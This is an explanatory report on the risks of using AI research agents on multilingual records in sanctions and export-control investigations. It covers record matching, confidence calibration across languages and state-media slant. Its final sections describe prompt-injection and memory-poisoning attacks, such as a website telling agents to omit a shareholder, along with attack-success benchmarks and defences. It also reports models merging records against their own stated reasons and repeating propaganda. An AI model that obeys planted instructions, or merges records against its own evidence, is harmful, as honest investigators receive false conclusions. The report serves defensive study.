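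Including names could even make Qwen3-8B less accurate. Chen and Zhang tested it on 108 pairs, and its accuracy fell from 94% with only the descriptions to 88% when they added the names. The difference could be chance, but all 13 of its errors with names were false merges, and it had judged ten of those pairs correctly without the names. In four cases, it noted in its explanation that the details conflicted but still answered "same". A reviewer should check that the agent's conclusion follows from its reasons, and could repeat the comparison with the names removed.

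The other four models scored 99% or 100% when given both names and descriptions. Real records rarely provide such good evidence. Chen and Zhang included only pairs with suitable sources on both sides. A typical record in OpenSanctions Pairs has five fields filled in, and only about one in seven records has an alias.

The descriptions also have to belong to the right person. Chen and Zhang repeated the test with descriptions of other people and told the models so. GPT-5.6 Sol answered "ambiguous" more than 90% of the time. Gemini still gave a yes or no to at least 93% of the pairs and was right on about half. An agent in an investigation would get no such warning, so one wrong merge could supply false evidence for the next comparison.

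### Which evidence to check first

It's safest to start with official registration numbers, then compare dates, addresses and relatives, and treat the name as weak evidence. A similar name is usually the reason the two records are being compared, so counting it again as strong proof exaggerates the case for a match.

A matching registration number is strong evidence that two records describe the same company if both give the same kind of number from the same country. Different numbers are harder to interpret because a company can have more than one.

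China's unified social credit code has 18 characters and usually also serves as the company's tax number, according to the OECD's *Information on Tax Identification Numbers*. Older records may contain a 15-digit tax number, a 15-digit business registration number or a nine-character organisation code. The last two appear in the State Council's 2015 plan for the unified code, which used the organisation code as the basis for the new one. The organisation code normally forms characters 9 to 17 of the unified code, so an agent can often connect an old record to a new one even though the full numbers don't match.

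Malaysia changed the format of its business registration numbers on October 11, 2019. The Companies Commission of Malaysia's *Implementation Of A New Registration Number Format For Business Entities* gives the example of AMS Setia Jaya Sdn. Bhd., whose number is 201901000005 (1312525-A), with the old format in brackets. A customs form might show only the old number and a bank record only the new one, so an agent that compares them directly would conclude that they belong to different companies. The agent should look up a registry document that shows both numbers.

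The new Malaysian registration number also provides a quick check on the rest of the record. Conventus Law (2020) explains that the first four digits give the year of registration and the next two the type of business, such as 01 for a local company and 02 for a foreign one. If a record describes a local company but the number has 02 in those two digits, either the description or the number is wrong.

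The Government of Vietnam's *Decree 168/2025/ND-CP on Enterprise Registration in Vietnam* (2025) gives each company a single enterprise number, which is also its tax number and cannot later be given to another entity. Branches and representative offices have their own numbers. Vietnam's Ministry of Finance's *Circular 90/2026/TT-BTC prescribing tax registration* (2026) gives an independent organisation ten digits, and a dependent unit such as a branch the same ten followed by a hyphen and three more. Matching the first ten digits can therefore link a branch to its company.

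Foreign suppliers are an exception that matters for export controls. Under the circular, a foreign contractor that pays its tax directly to the Vietnamese authorities receives a separate ten-digit number for each contract, so the same supplier can appear under different tax numbers. If the Vietnamese customer pays the tax instead, the supplier may have a 13-digit number based on one issued to the customer. An agent that assumes every 13-digit number belongs to a branch would wrongly treat the supplier as a branch of the customer.

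A matching number also doesn't mean the owners are the same, because a Vietnamese company keeps its tax number when someone sells, gives away or inherits it. If a sanctioned person sold the company in 2024, a shipment in 2026 with the same number is evidence about the company but not about that person. The agent has to find out who owned the company on the date of the shipment.

The agent should check separately for typing errors. The last digit of Vietnam's ten-digit number is a check digit, which ordinary software can calculate from the others, and the Chinese code has a check character. If two numbers differ by one digit and one fails the check, a typing error is more likely than two different companies. If both pass, the agent should treat the difference as real until a registry record shows otherwise.

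People have official numbers too, but records often leave them out or use different kinds. The OECD notes that China bases a person's tax number on their identity card or passport, depending on which they registered with. Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam’s Personal Tax Code* reports that Vietnamese citizens' 12-digit personal numbers are replacing their separate tax codes. An old tax code and a new personal number can therefore differ even when they belong to the same person.

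When the records have no comparable number, the agent has to combine weaker evidence:

- **Dates:** A full date of birth or incorporation is much more useful than a year. A swapped day and month, or a difference of one day, calls for another look at the source, not an automatic rejection.
- **Addresses:** A shared home address is stronger evidence than a shared office address, because a corporate services firm may register hundreds of companies at one office. Different countries don't rule out a match. In OpenSanctions Pairs, 12,453 matching pairs have no country in common.
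- **Relatives and colleagues:** A father's name distinguished the two Khalid Mehmoods. It is often available in Malay names as well, after *bin* or *binti*. For companies, the directors and shareholders serve a similar purpose.

These details are stronger evidence if they come from independent sources. Three business directories that copied the same birth date from one newspaper count as one piece of evidence. An empty field is not evidence for or against a match.

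The agent should be able to answer "same", "different" or "not enough evidence", and should name the fields that support its answer. It should also keep the original records separate after linking them, so that a reviewer can undo a mistaken match without sorting through everything the agent later concluded from it. This matters most when a case depends on several matches in a row. If each of five matches has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is only about 90%.

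## Knowing how far to trust the agent's stated confidence

Few investigators have time to check everything an agent reports. One way to save time is to ask the agent how confident it is, accept the findings above a threshold, and have a person check the rest. This works only if findings given 90% confidence are correct about equally often in every language of the case, and in most tests they aren't.

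### Three measures and an example

In an invented example, an agent reports 100 findings from English records and 100 from Vietnamese ones. In each language, it states 90% confidence in 60 findings and 60% confidence in the other 40. A reviewer then checks all 200.

| Stated confidence | Findings per language | Right in English | Right in Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 54 (90%) | 45 (75%) |
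| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 20 (50%) |

Calibration error is the average distance between stated confidence and the share of findings that are right. To calculate it, you group the findings by confidence and weight each group by its size:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of findings) × |average confidence − share right|

In English, both differences are zero, so the error is 0. In Vietnamese, the error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. The formula uses only the size of each difference, so an underconfident agent can have the same error as an overconfident one.

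The Brier score looks at each finding separately. With p for the stated confidence and y equal to 1 if the finding is right and 0 if it is wrong, the formula is:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

A lower score is better. A finding stated at 90% adds 0.01 to the total if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. The agent scores 0.15 in English and 0.23 in Vietnamese. Its calibration in English is perfect, but its score there is above zero because 22 of the findings are wrong.

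AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well confidence separates right findings from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right finding has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(p of right > p of wrong) + ½ × P(p of right = p of wrong)

Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. The invented agent has an AUROC of 71% in English and 63% in Vietnamese.

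Because AUROC depends only on how an agent's confidence orders its findings, an agent can rank them well and still be overconfident in all of them. For example, suppose an agent states 95% for a group of findings of which 70% are right, and 85% for an equally large group of which 30% are right. Its AUROC is 70%, about the same as the English agent's, but its calibration error is 0.40. Conversely, an agent that states its average accuracy as its confidence in every finding has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which findings to check.

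Suppose the investigator accepts every finding stated at 90% confidence. In both languages, the investigator accepts 60 findings and sends 40 to a reviewer, but 6 of the accepted findings are wrong in English and 15 are wrong in Vietnamese. If each finding names a company as a buyer of restricted chips, the investigator wrongly accuses more than twice as many companies in Vietnamese, even though the reviewer's workload is the same. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the agent never states more than 90%. To reach 90% accuracy in Vietnamese, a person would have to check the "90%" findings too.

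### High- and low-resource languages

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, measured calibration in eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They asked multiple-choice questions and took the probability a model gave its chosen option as its confidence. The table shows results, in percentages, for two of the models on MMMLU, a set of exam questions in 15 languages. English has its own column here, although Zhou and colleagues count it among the high-resource languages.

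| Model and measure | English | Eight other high-resource languages | Six low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3, calibration error | 4.6 | 23.8 | 23.0 |
| LLaMA3, AUROC | 80.4 | 65.8 | 61.1 |
| Aya, calibration error | 20.7 | 24.7 | 29.6 |
| Aya, AUROC | 74.7 | 70.4 | 65.2 |

Both models ranked their answers better in languages with more training text. But LLaMA3's calibration error differed greatly between English and the other languages, and was about the same in the two non-English groups.

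The models also erred in different directions. Outside English, LLaMA3 was underconfident on average, with 35% confidence and 41% accuracy. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident everywhere, including in English. An investigator therefore can't correct an agent's confidence in foreign-language findings by subtracting a standard amount.

The calibration errors on this test are probably too high. A Brier score can't be lower than the square of the calibration error, but some of the published scores are. For Mistral in Bengali, Zhou and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.117 and a calibration error of 0.497, whose square is 0.247. Perhaps the calculation gave too much weight to groups with very few answers. AUROC doesn't use groups, so this problem wouldn't affect it.

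Their results on Belebele, a reading test, don't break the rule, and they include Malay and Vietnamese. These are LLaMA3's scores on 400 questions per language, in percent:

| Language | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8 | 4.0 | 87.9 |
| Vietnamese | 83.5 | 8.7 | 78.4 |
| Malay | 82.5 | 9.5 | 82.9 |
| Chinese (two versions of the test) | 76.5 and 81.2 | 30.6 and 24.4 | 71.2 and 68.9 |

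Chinese has by far the most training text of the three foreign languages, but LLaMA3's confidence was least reliable in Chinese. The problem seems to be with LLaMA3 rather than the language, because on the exam questions, the confidence of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 separated right answers from wrong ones better in Chinese than in English, with an AUROC of 85% against 78%.

Investigators usually see a confidence score that the agent writes, not a probability from inside the model. Zhou and colleagues also tested written scores, by asking LLaMA3 general-knowledge questions and having it rate its confidence from 1 to 9. The calibration error was 27% in English and averaged 41% in six other languages.

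Asking an agent to state its confidence in words instead of numbers may not widen the gap between languages. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) found only minor differences between English and Chinese prompts in how models interpreted expressions of probability. But those models are now old, and a model that interprets "probably" correctly may still use it at the wrong time.

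An agent's stated confidence can also depend on the language in which it is asked for. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, had ten open models judge whether their own answers were true. Changing only the language of the instruction, while keeping each answer the same, moved the average calibration error by up to 4 points. In one extreme case, a model gave a correct French answer a confidence of 100% when the instruction was in English or French, but less than 0.1% when it was in Chinese or Hindi. An organisation that compares confidence across cases should always ask for it in the same language and with the same wording.

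### What a single threshold costs

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a threshold chosen in English is used for other languages. The researchers tested 25 open decision models, which are language models trained to choose from a list of options and give each a probability. A company might use one to decide whether a request is harmful or which tool an agent should call. The tests cover 17 kinds of task in English and 13 other languages, with the same items in each language wherever possible.

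For each model, Du and colleagues chose the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it to the other languages. In the table, changes are in percentage points compared with English, and the other figures are percentages.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1 |
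| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8 |
| Vietnamese | −2.6 | −1.4 | 93.3 |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0 |

The models' confidence fell outside English, but by less than their accuracy did. Out of 1,000 accepted answers, 50 would be wrong in English, 62 in Malay, 67 in Vietnamese, 69 in Chinese and 100 in Tamil. For the three languages in this investigation, the increase in errors is modest and much smaller than in the invented example.

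The average combines very different results across tasks. The models sorted texts by topic as accurately in other languages as in English. But when they had to judge whether one statement follows from another, their accuracy fell by 9.8 points and their confidence by only 4.0. That task is closer to what an investigator does when deciding whether a filing supports an accusation.

Test questions translated by AI can also make a model look better than it is. Du and colleagues gave models the same inference questions in two Vietnamese versions, one translated by people and one by an AI model. The models were right 77% of the time and overconfident by 8 points on the human translation, compared with 86% and 2 points on the AI translation. This may partly explain the small loss in Malay, because that test had no human Malay translation.

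### How much applies to frontier agents

Very little of this evidence comes from the strongest models. Zhou and colleagues tested one LLaMA model with 70 billion parameters, but their other models had at most 14 billion. Yeom and colleagues' models had 3 to 14 billion, and the decision models had 26 to 57 billion. All of these models answered set questions without having to search for evidence.

The leading closed models are fairly well calibrated overall. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reported a calibration error of 6.7% for GPT-5, 6.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 34% for the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Those are overall scores, so they don't show how calibration varies by language. Newer models have since replaced all four.

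The most relevant result is still from Lu and colleagues' search test, where even the best agent became less well calibrated when the evidence wasn't in English. A research agent has to judge both whether it understood its documents and whether it missed any. A model that is well calibrated on quiz questions could still be bad at judging whether it missed documents.

### Setting thresholds by language

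The simplest remedy is to set a separate confidence threshold for each language, using findings that someone has already checked. This works with any agent that states its confidence and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Du and colleagues tried this with 50, 200 and 500 checked answers per language, aiming for 95% accuracy among the accepted answers. With 50, accuracy on other questions was 93.6% in Chinese and Vietnamese and 93.8% in Malay, hardly better than with the English threshold. With 200, it was 94.6% to 94.7%, and using 500 added only 0.1 to 0.3 points. About 200 checked findings per language therefore seems a reasonable target, although an agent's findings vary more than test questions and may require a larger sample.

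A better threshold gives reviewers more work because fewer answers pass it. At 95% accuracy, the models could accept about 84% of answers in English, but only 72% of the same answers in Chinese and 74% in Vietnamese. For every 1,000 findings, reviewers would therefore have to check about 280 in Chinese, compared with 160 in English. The models could accept 79% of answers in Malay, compared with 85% in English. In Tamil, they could accept only 60%.

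The extra reviews are necessary because the models' confidence also ranked right answers above wrong ones less reliably outside English. In Chinese, for instance, AUROC fell from 87.8% to 85.1%. Moving the threshold can't correct a worse ranking. With the name-matching model that Gopal and colleagues tested, by contrast, the ranking stayed good and most of the problem was the threshold.

### Correcting the numbers

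An organisation can also correct the agent's stated confidence. In the invented example, it could treat 90% confidence in a Vietnamese finding as 75%, and 60% as 50%, which would reduce the calibration error from 0.13 to zero without changing AUROC. But the 75% comes from only 60 findings, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 64% to 86%.

Du and colleagues used a standard version of this called temperature scaling, which uses one adjustable number to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It requires access to those probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. With 500 checked answers in each language, it reduced the average calibration error outside English from 4.1% to 2.9%.

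A correction based only on English was less reliable. On average, it left the models about 2 points too cautious in other languages. For the two models built on Qwen3.5, it raised the error from 4.8% to 13.6%.

Mixing calibration examples from several languages works well only if the model errs in the same way in all of them. Zhou and colleagues fitted a single temperature to examples from all 15 languages. Aya was overconfident in every language, and its Brier score improved from 0.30 to 0.24. LLaMA3's score barely changed, from 0.230 to 0.226, because a correction that suits one language can make another worse.

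Training on several languages had mixed results too. When Du and colleagues replaced English-only training data with data in 14 languages, the extra overconfidence outside English fell from 2.1 to 1.1 points for Gemma 4 but stayed at about 1 point for Qwen3.8. *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* reports improvements in smaller models from putting examples in the prompt, which doesn't require retraining.

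### Reading confidence from inside the model

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the last one produces the answer. Zhou and colleagues found that, in languages other than English, layers a little before the last often gave more reliable confidence estimates. They suspect that the final layers are too specialised in English.

For each language, Zhou and colleagues' method picks the layers that are better calibrated than the final layer and averages their probabilities. For the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised AUROC from 65% to 79% and improved the Brier score from 0.22 to 0.16. The method requires checked examples in every language. The researchers used 1,000, but 500 led to nearly the same choice of layers.

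To avoid needing examples in each new language, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, trained a probe only on French answers and then used it on English, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal state and estimates the chance that the model's answer is right. The table compares the probe with the confidence stated by the model, Qwen3 8B, on general-knowledge questions. All figures are percentages.

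| Language | AUROC: probe | AUROC: stated confidence | Calibration error: probe | Calibration error: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 82 | 75 | 20 | 59 |
| Russian | 80 | 72 | 16 | 61 |
| Japanese | 64 | 67 | 16 | 72 |

The model answered fewer than one in five of these questions correctly but still stated high confidence, which explains the very large errors in the last column. The probe, which was trained on French, was much better calibrated in all three languages. It also ranked the Spanish and Russian answers better, but not the Japanese ones. A probe trained on Japanese reached an AUROC of 87%, so using the French probe for Japanese makes the ranking noticeably worse.

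Ranking mostly got worse as languages became less similar to French. Calibration depended more on whether the model was about as accurate in the new language as in French. On a second set of questions, the probe's calibration error in Russian was 42%, so a good result on one task doesn't guarantee a good one on another. The test didn't include Chinese, Malay or Vietnamese.

Both methods need access to the model's internal layers. An organisation has this access when it runs an open model on its own computers, but not when it uses a closed agent through a website or a standard interface.

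### Agreement between repeated runs

With any agent, an investigator can run the same task several times and compare the answers. If three runs give the same owner, the investigator has somewhat more reason to believe the answer than if they give three different ones. This costs several times as much as a single run, and none of the calibration studies above measures how well it works in different languages.

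Caciolai and colleagues' phone tasks give a rough idea of the limits of using disagreement between runs to catch errors. In Mandarin, Claude Opus 4.7's three runs had mixed results on 30% of tasks, which disagreement might have flagged, but all three failed on another 29%. In English, all three failed on 17%.

Three failed runs can agree with one another, as when Claude deleted both American contacts in every Mandarin run. Repeated runs share the same model and often the same search tool, so they can repeat the same misunderstanding or miss the same document. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to send a finding to a reviewer, but the review shouldn't be skipped just because the runs agree.

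### Who gets a second look

Confidence can also determine which language gets the most attention. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines a system in which a small model answers every question and passes the uncertain ones to a larger model. The study used three pairs of open models, each model with 4 billion parameters or fewer, and questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The system ranked the questions from all four languages together by confidence and passed on the lowest half.

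Across the nine combinations of model pair and test, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest shares escalated ranged from 3 to 30 percentage points. English had the lowest share in five combinations and Bangla in three, so the language with less training text wasn't always the one at a disadvantage.

Hossen and colleagues then passed on the least confident half within each language. Overall accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the original method in seven of the nine combinations, and differed by less than 1 point in the other two. Passing on a fixed share from each language therefore loses little accuracy and stops one language from taking up most of the reviewers' time.

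The same approach makes sense when a person does the second check. If an agent is overconfident about Vietnamese records, a single queue for all languages, ranked by stated confidence, will put Vietnamese findings too far down the list. Giving each language an equal share of review time is a reasonable start, but once reviewers know how often the agent is wrong in each language, they should spend more time on the languages with more errors.

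They should also check some of the findings that the agent is most sure about. On a test of knowledge and reasoning, low confidence was hardly better than chance at identifying the errors that the larger model could correct. The small models were wrong 63% to 86% of the time even on the fifth of answers with the highest confidence. Stronger agents should do much better, but only checking a random sample of high-confidence findings in each language can show whether they do.

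## Sources written to mislead the agent

An agent can make all the mistakes above even when its sources are honest. But governments, companies and people under investigation have reasons to influence what others find out about them. They can publish false or slanted content for the agent to believe, or plant instructions in a document for it to obey. Each needs its own defence, because checking facts doesn't stop an agent from following planted instructions, and it can still believe false content when its actions are limited.

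### False claims in English, Mandarin and Russian

The most reassuring result comes from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which the American broadcaster produced with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. The test used 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, with two questions about each: one asked neutrally whether the event had happened, and the other assumed that it had. Six popular chatbots with web access answered all 30 questions and debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six pointed out the false premise.

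The AI summaries at the top of search results did worse, and those from Microsoft Bing failed to debunk most of the stories. An agent that relies on these summaries instead of opening the pages could repeat their mistakes.

NPR asked its questions only in English. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots for NewsGuard on ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. When asked ordinary questions, the chatbots repeated the false claim 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The English result is close to NPR's, where about a quarter of answers failed to debunk the story.

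The gap between the two languages is less certain than it looks. Each percentage is based on 220 answers about the same ten claims, and the chatbots gave about 20 more false answers in Mandarin than in English. The breakdown by topic implies that at most 32% of the Mandarin answers were false, so the gap may be slightly smaller. Each chatbot gave only 20 answers per language, so Meta AI's increase from 10% in English to 25% in Mandarin, the largest in relative terms, is a difference of three answers. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. Some of the versions on NewsGuard's list, such as Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2, were old by July 2026.

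The subject made at least as much difference as the language. Half the claims were about Taiwan and half about Western countries.

| Subject of the false claim | Repeated in English | Repeated in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Western countries | 15% | 25% |
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |

The chatbots did worse on Taiwanese topics in English than on Western topics in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez suggest that international media give local Taiwanese news little coverage, so Chinese state media supply much of what the chatbots find. Most investigations concern companies that get even less coverage than Taiwanese politics.

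English sources aren't necessarily safer. When asked in Mandarin about an invented petition against Taiwan's president, Microsoft's Copilot repeated the claim and cited the English-language site AmigoNews.net. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, had linked the site to a network of 13 fake news sites run by Chinese state media employees.

For Russian, the best evidence is Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor*, a project that asks models the same political questions in several languages. In September 2026 it compared 98 answers in Russian, each with the same model's English answer to the same question. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of the Russian answers and none of the English ones. Mistral accounted for seven of the 14, Claude and Qwen for three each, and DeepSeek for one.

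These counts cover the sources the search returned, which the models may not have read or believed. Policy Genome warns that some of the saved lists are incomplete, and it used OpenRouter, the service that had switched Gazzetta's search engine without notice. In one case, though, Mistral's Russian answer about Armenia's 2026 election clearly followed an article from fondsk.ru, a site under EU sanctions.

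Some answers changed with the language even when the model couldn't search. Policy Genome asked why the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election had been annulled. In two of three test rounds, Qwen3.7 Plus accepted in Russian that the annulment had happened but denied it in English and Romanian. A court had annulled the election, so only the Russian answers were correct on this point. An investigator who trusted the English answer, or the answer given in most of the languages, would have wrongly concluded that there had been no annulment.

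Other differences were matters of definition or emphasis. Asked whether the National Rally, Marine Le Pen's party in France, is pro-Russian, Grok 4.6 opened with "yes" in Ukrainian and "no" in French, though it acknowledged the party's ties to Russia in both languages. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in English, Russian and German described attacks on prospective candidates in France's 2027 election, but its French answer left them out. The question hadn't named an election year, which may explain part of the difference. An investigator should therefore include the date, place and company's full name in a question before comparing answers across languages.

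Policy Genome also found two questions on which none of the seven models showed a confirmed difference in meaning between languages. The questions were whether the US president can cancel or postpone the 2026 congressional elections, and whether non-citizens vote in large enough numbers to change federal results. Both subjects are widely covered, which may have made the answers more consistent, but two questions are too few to establish that.

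### How state media influences the answers

State media can influence a model during training, before it searches for anything. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies covering training data, training experiments and commercial models. Commercial models answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more positively in Chinese than in English. Across countries, models also favoured governments more in the languages of countries with less media freedom. The team's article for Good Authority, a political science site, names Vietnam as one of those countries.

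Waight and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison between countries shows only a correlation, because countries with little media freedom differ from others in many ways. Their causal evidence comes from China. They found text from state-coordinated media in training data, and further training on such text made a model more favourable to the Chinese government. They audited commercial models in 2023 and 2024, so the size of the effect may have changed since.

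Later tests with other models found a similar pattern. All 11 models in *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025), including those built outside China, gave more pro-China answers in Mandarin than in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text. About 16% of their answers to Chinese prompts followed the Chinese state's framing, compared with 6% for English prompts. Slanted answers are harder for an investigator to notice than refusals, and the models refused slightly less often in Chinese (3.4% against 4.9%), so refusals wouldn't have alerted anyone to the difference.

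Estimates of how much state media is in training data depend on how it is counted. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that state media sites supplied only 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb, a large public collection of web text for training models. But Lin and Blachez report that Waight and colleagues found that almost a quarter of the text about Chinese political leaders and institutions in one training dataset overlapped substantially with state-coordinated wording.

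Both figures can be right. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites as a share of all Chinese text, on any subject. Waight and colleagues looked at one political subject and went by wording, so they also caught copies on other sites. For an investigation, the share among texts on the subject of the case matters more than the share across the whole language.

State media also changes a model's answers when the model finds it through search. Li and colleagues gave models articles from different countries' state media and asked about territorial disputes. The answers shifted towards the claims of the country the articles came from, and the effect was strongest for articles in English, which those outlets write for foreign readers. Restricting the agent to English sources therefore doesn't avoid the problem.

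The choice of model may matter too. Mediaweek's *Study* (2026) reports another NewsGuard audit, in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk false pro-China claims 53% of the time. Organisations that can't send data to an outside provider often run Chinese models such as Qwen or DeepSeek themselves, as Huyut did for the Turkish bank. A model that reads Chinese contracts well could still judge a Chinese government denial poorly.

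All of these tests used political questions. None asked who owns a company or whether a shipment arrived, where a slanted answer seems less likely. The risk is probably higher when a case touches on politics, as investigations of export controls or the Uyghur region usually do. In the collection that Li and colleagues searched, 17.8% of the Uyghur-language pages came from state media, the highest share of any language. Censorship makes this worse by removing pages that would contradict the official account, so an agent may find several sources that agree and none that disagree.

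### When there are few other pages

A false page is more likely to mislead an agent that finds few other sources. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

Malay and Vietnamese could both have this problem. All the Vietnamese state media that Li and colleagues found is under government editorial control. It contributed 1.22 million non-English pages to the collection, nearly three times as many as China's state media. Neither language is among the 14 with the highest shares of state media, all above 5%. But Malay makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl's pages by Keenable's count, so even a small number of planted pages could stand out.

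A small Malaysian trading firm may have a registry entry, its own website and a few directory listings that copy the website. If the firm describes itself as an authorised Nvidia distributor, an agent may find that claim on five pages and treat it as well established, even though the claim on all five came from the firm. A false accusation by a competitor could spread in the same way. Nobody seems to have measured how few pages it takes to change an agent's answer in Malay or Vietnamese.

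*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) suggests that smaller languages are also more exposed during training. It estimated how much of each Wikipedia an attacker could alter in the copies used to train models. For about 35 languages other than English, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The researchers thought such high rates were very unlikely in practice because Wikipedia would block the attacker. Their more lasting finding was that many of these Wikipedias were more vulnerable than the English one, and that training data in other languages relied more heavily on Wikipedia.

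### Instructions planted in documents

A planted instruction can mislead an agent without giving it any false information about the case. A company that expects scrutiny could add text to its website instructing any agent that reads it to leave out a shareholder. If the agent obeys, its report will wrongly clear the company even though every statement in it is true. Unlike a request for harmful help, the instruction comes from a document rather than from the user, who is honest.

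Hofman, Brokman and colleagues (2025) published the first multilingual benchmark of agents' security in *MAPS*. They translated 400 tasks from an English security benchmark into 11 languages. The attacks include prompt injections, false entries in the agent's memory and attempts to make it misuse its tools. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Language of the task | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, task first translated into English | Qwen2 7B |
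|---|---|---|---|
| English | 32.7 | n/a | 48.2 |
| Chinese | 58.7 | 35.5 | 44.7 |
| Japanese | 56.0 | 49.0 | 48.9 |
| Portuguese | 57.0 | 30.5 | 63.8 |
| Arabic | 42.5 | 42.5 | 51.6 |
| Hebrew | 40.5 | 48.0 | 57.1 |
| Average of all 11 languages | 47.3 | 40.4 | 57.2 |

GPT-5-mini was least vulnerable in English and most vulnerable in Chinese. A shortage of training text can't be the main reason, because Chinese and Portuguese have far more of it than Hebrew. Chinese was the safest of the 12 languages for Qwen2, a Chinese model, so which language is most vulnerable depends on the model. Translating the task into English first removed nearly all of GPT-5-mini's extra risk in Chinese, but it had no effect in Arabic and increased the risk in Hebrew.

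On ordinary tasks, accuracy on questions that required real-world research fell from 47% in English to an average of 36% in the other languages, while accuracy on mathematics and coding hardly changed.

An agent can score well on ordinary tasks in a language and still be vulnerable to attacks in it. When Hofman and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini with research questions and with attacks, Japanese had the highest accuracy of the 11 languages (51%) but also one of the highest rates of successful attacks (56%).

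Two features of MAPS limit how far its results apply to investigations. The researchers translated the user's task but left the tools and documents in English, whereas an English-speaking investigator would give the task in English and have the agent read records in other languages. Hofman and colleagues also write in one place that they left the adversarial prompts unchanged and in another that direct translations of them were enough to succeed, so it is unclear whether the agent was obeying Chinese or English instructions.

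### English instructions in foreign documents

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an investigator's situation because it changes the language of the document. It studies assistants that remember facts about the user between conversations. Text planted in the document is meant to make the assistant save a false memory, which can then influence later work. In an investigation, the agent might wrongly remember that its user has already cleared a certain supplier.

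The multilingual test used 200 documents, ten in each of 20 languages, including Chinese and Indonesian but not Malay or Vietnamese. The documents were mostly BBC news articles, and the planted text stayed in English. The table shows how often the assistant saved the false memory, in percent. The last two columns are for attacks that the researchers adapted to get past the defence.

| Model | English documents, no defence | Other languages, no defence | Other languages, fixed warning and marked documents | Other languages, optimised warning |
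|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 49.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 87.5 | 3.5 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 95.5 | 54.0 | 17.0 |

The document's language made almost no difference, except perhaps for Kimi. The English column covers false memories about the user's preferences and beliefs. False memories meant to change the assistant's actions were harder to plant in English, especially in Claude, where only 6.5% succeeded.

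Results varied far more between defences than between languages. The two defences are both instructions to the model. The first adds a standard warning and marks the document as untrusted, and the second uses a warning that software improved through repeated testing. Both stopped every adapted attack on Claude and Gemini, but the first let through about half of the attacks on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, and the second let through about half of those on Kimi. An organisation that changes its model should therefore test its defences again, even if it keeps the same warning.

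A reviewer who can't read Chinese may still notice an English instruction in a Chinese document if it is visible on the page, whereas an instruction in Chinese would look to them like the rest of the text. The attack rates don't reflect this difference.

### Instructions in other languages

The few tests that translated the planted instructions themselves are small or use weak models. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) translated English attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.0 into German, Spanish, French and Chinese. About 74% became less successful, especially those that had worked best in English. Some of the weaker ones became more successful, with the largest increase in Chinese. According to the paper, this was not a systematic study.

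In *MIPIAD*, Muhtadi and Tazwar (2026) tested seven small open models on English and Bangla documents, each with planted text in the same language. On average, 31% of attacks succeeded in English and 26% in Bangla. They added a filter that checks each document and warns the model if it seems to contain an instruction. The filter reduced the success rate by about 10 percentage points in English but only 6 in Bangla. For Qwen3.5-9B, the model it helped most, the rate fell from 41% to 11% in English but only from 45% to 33% in Bangla.

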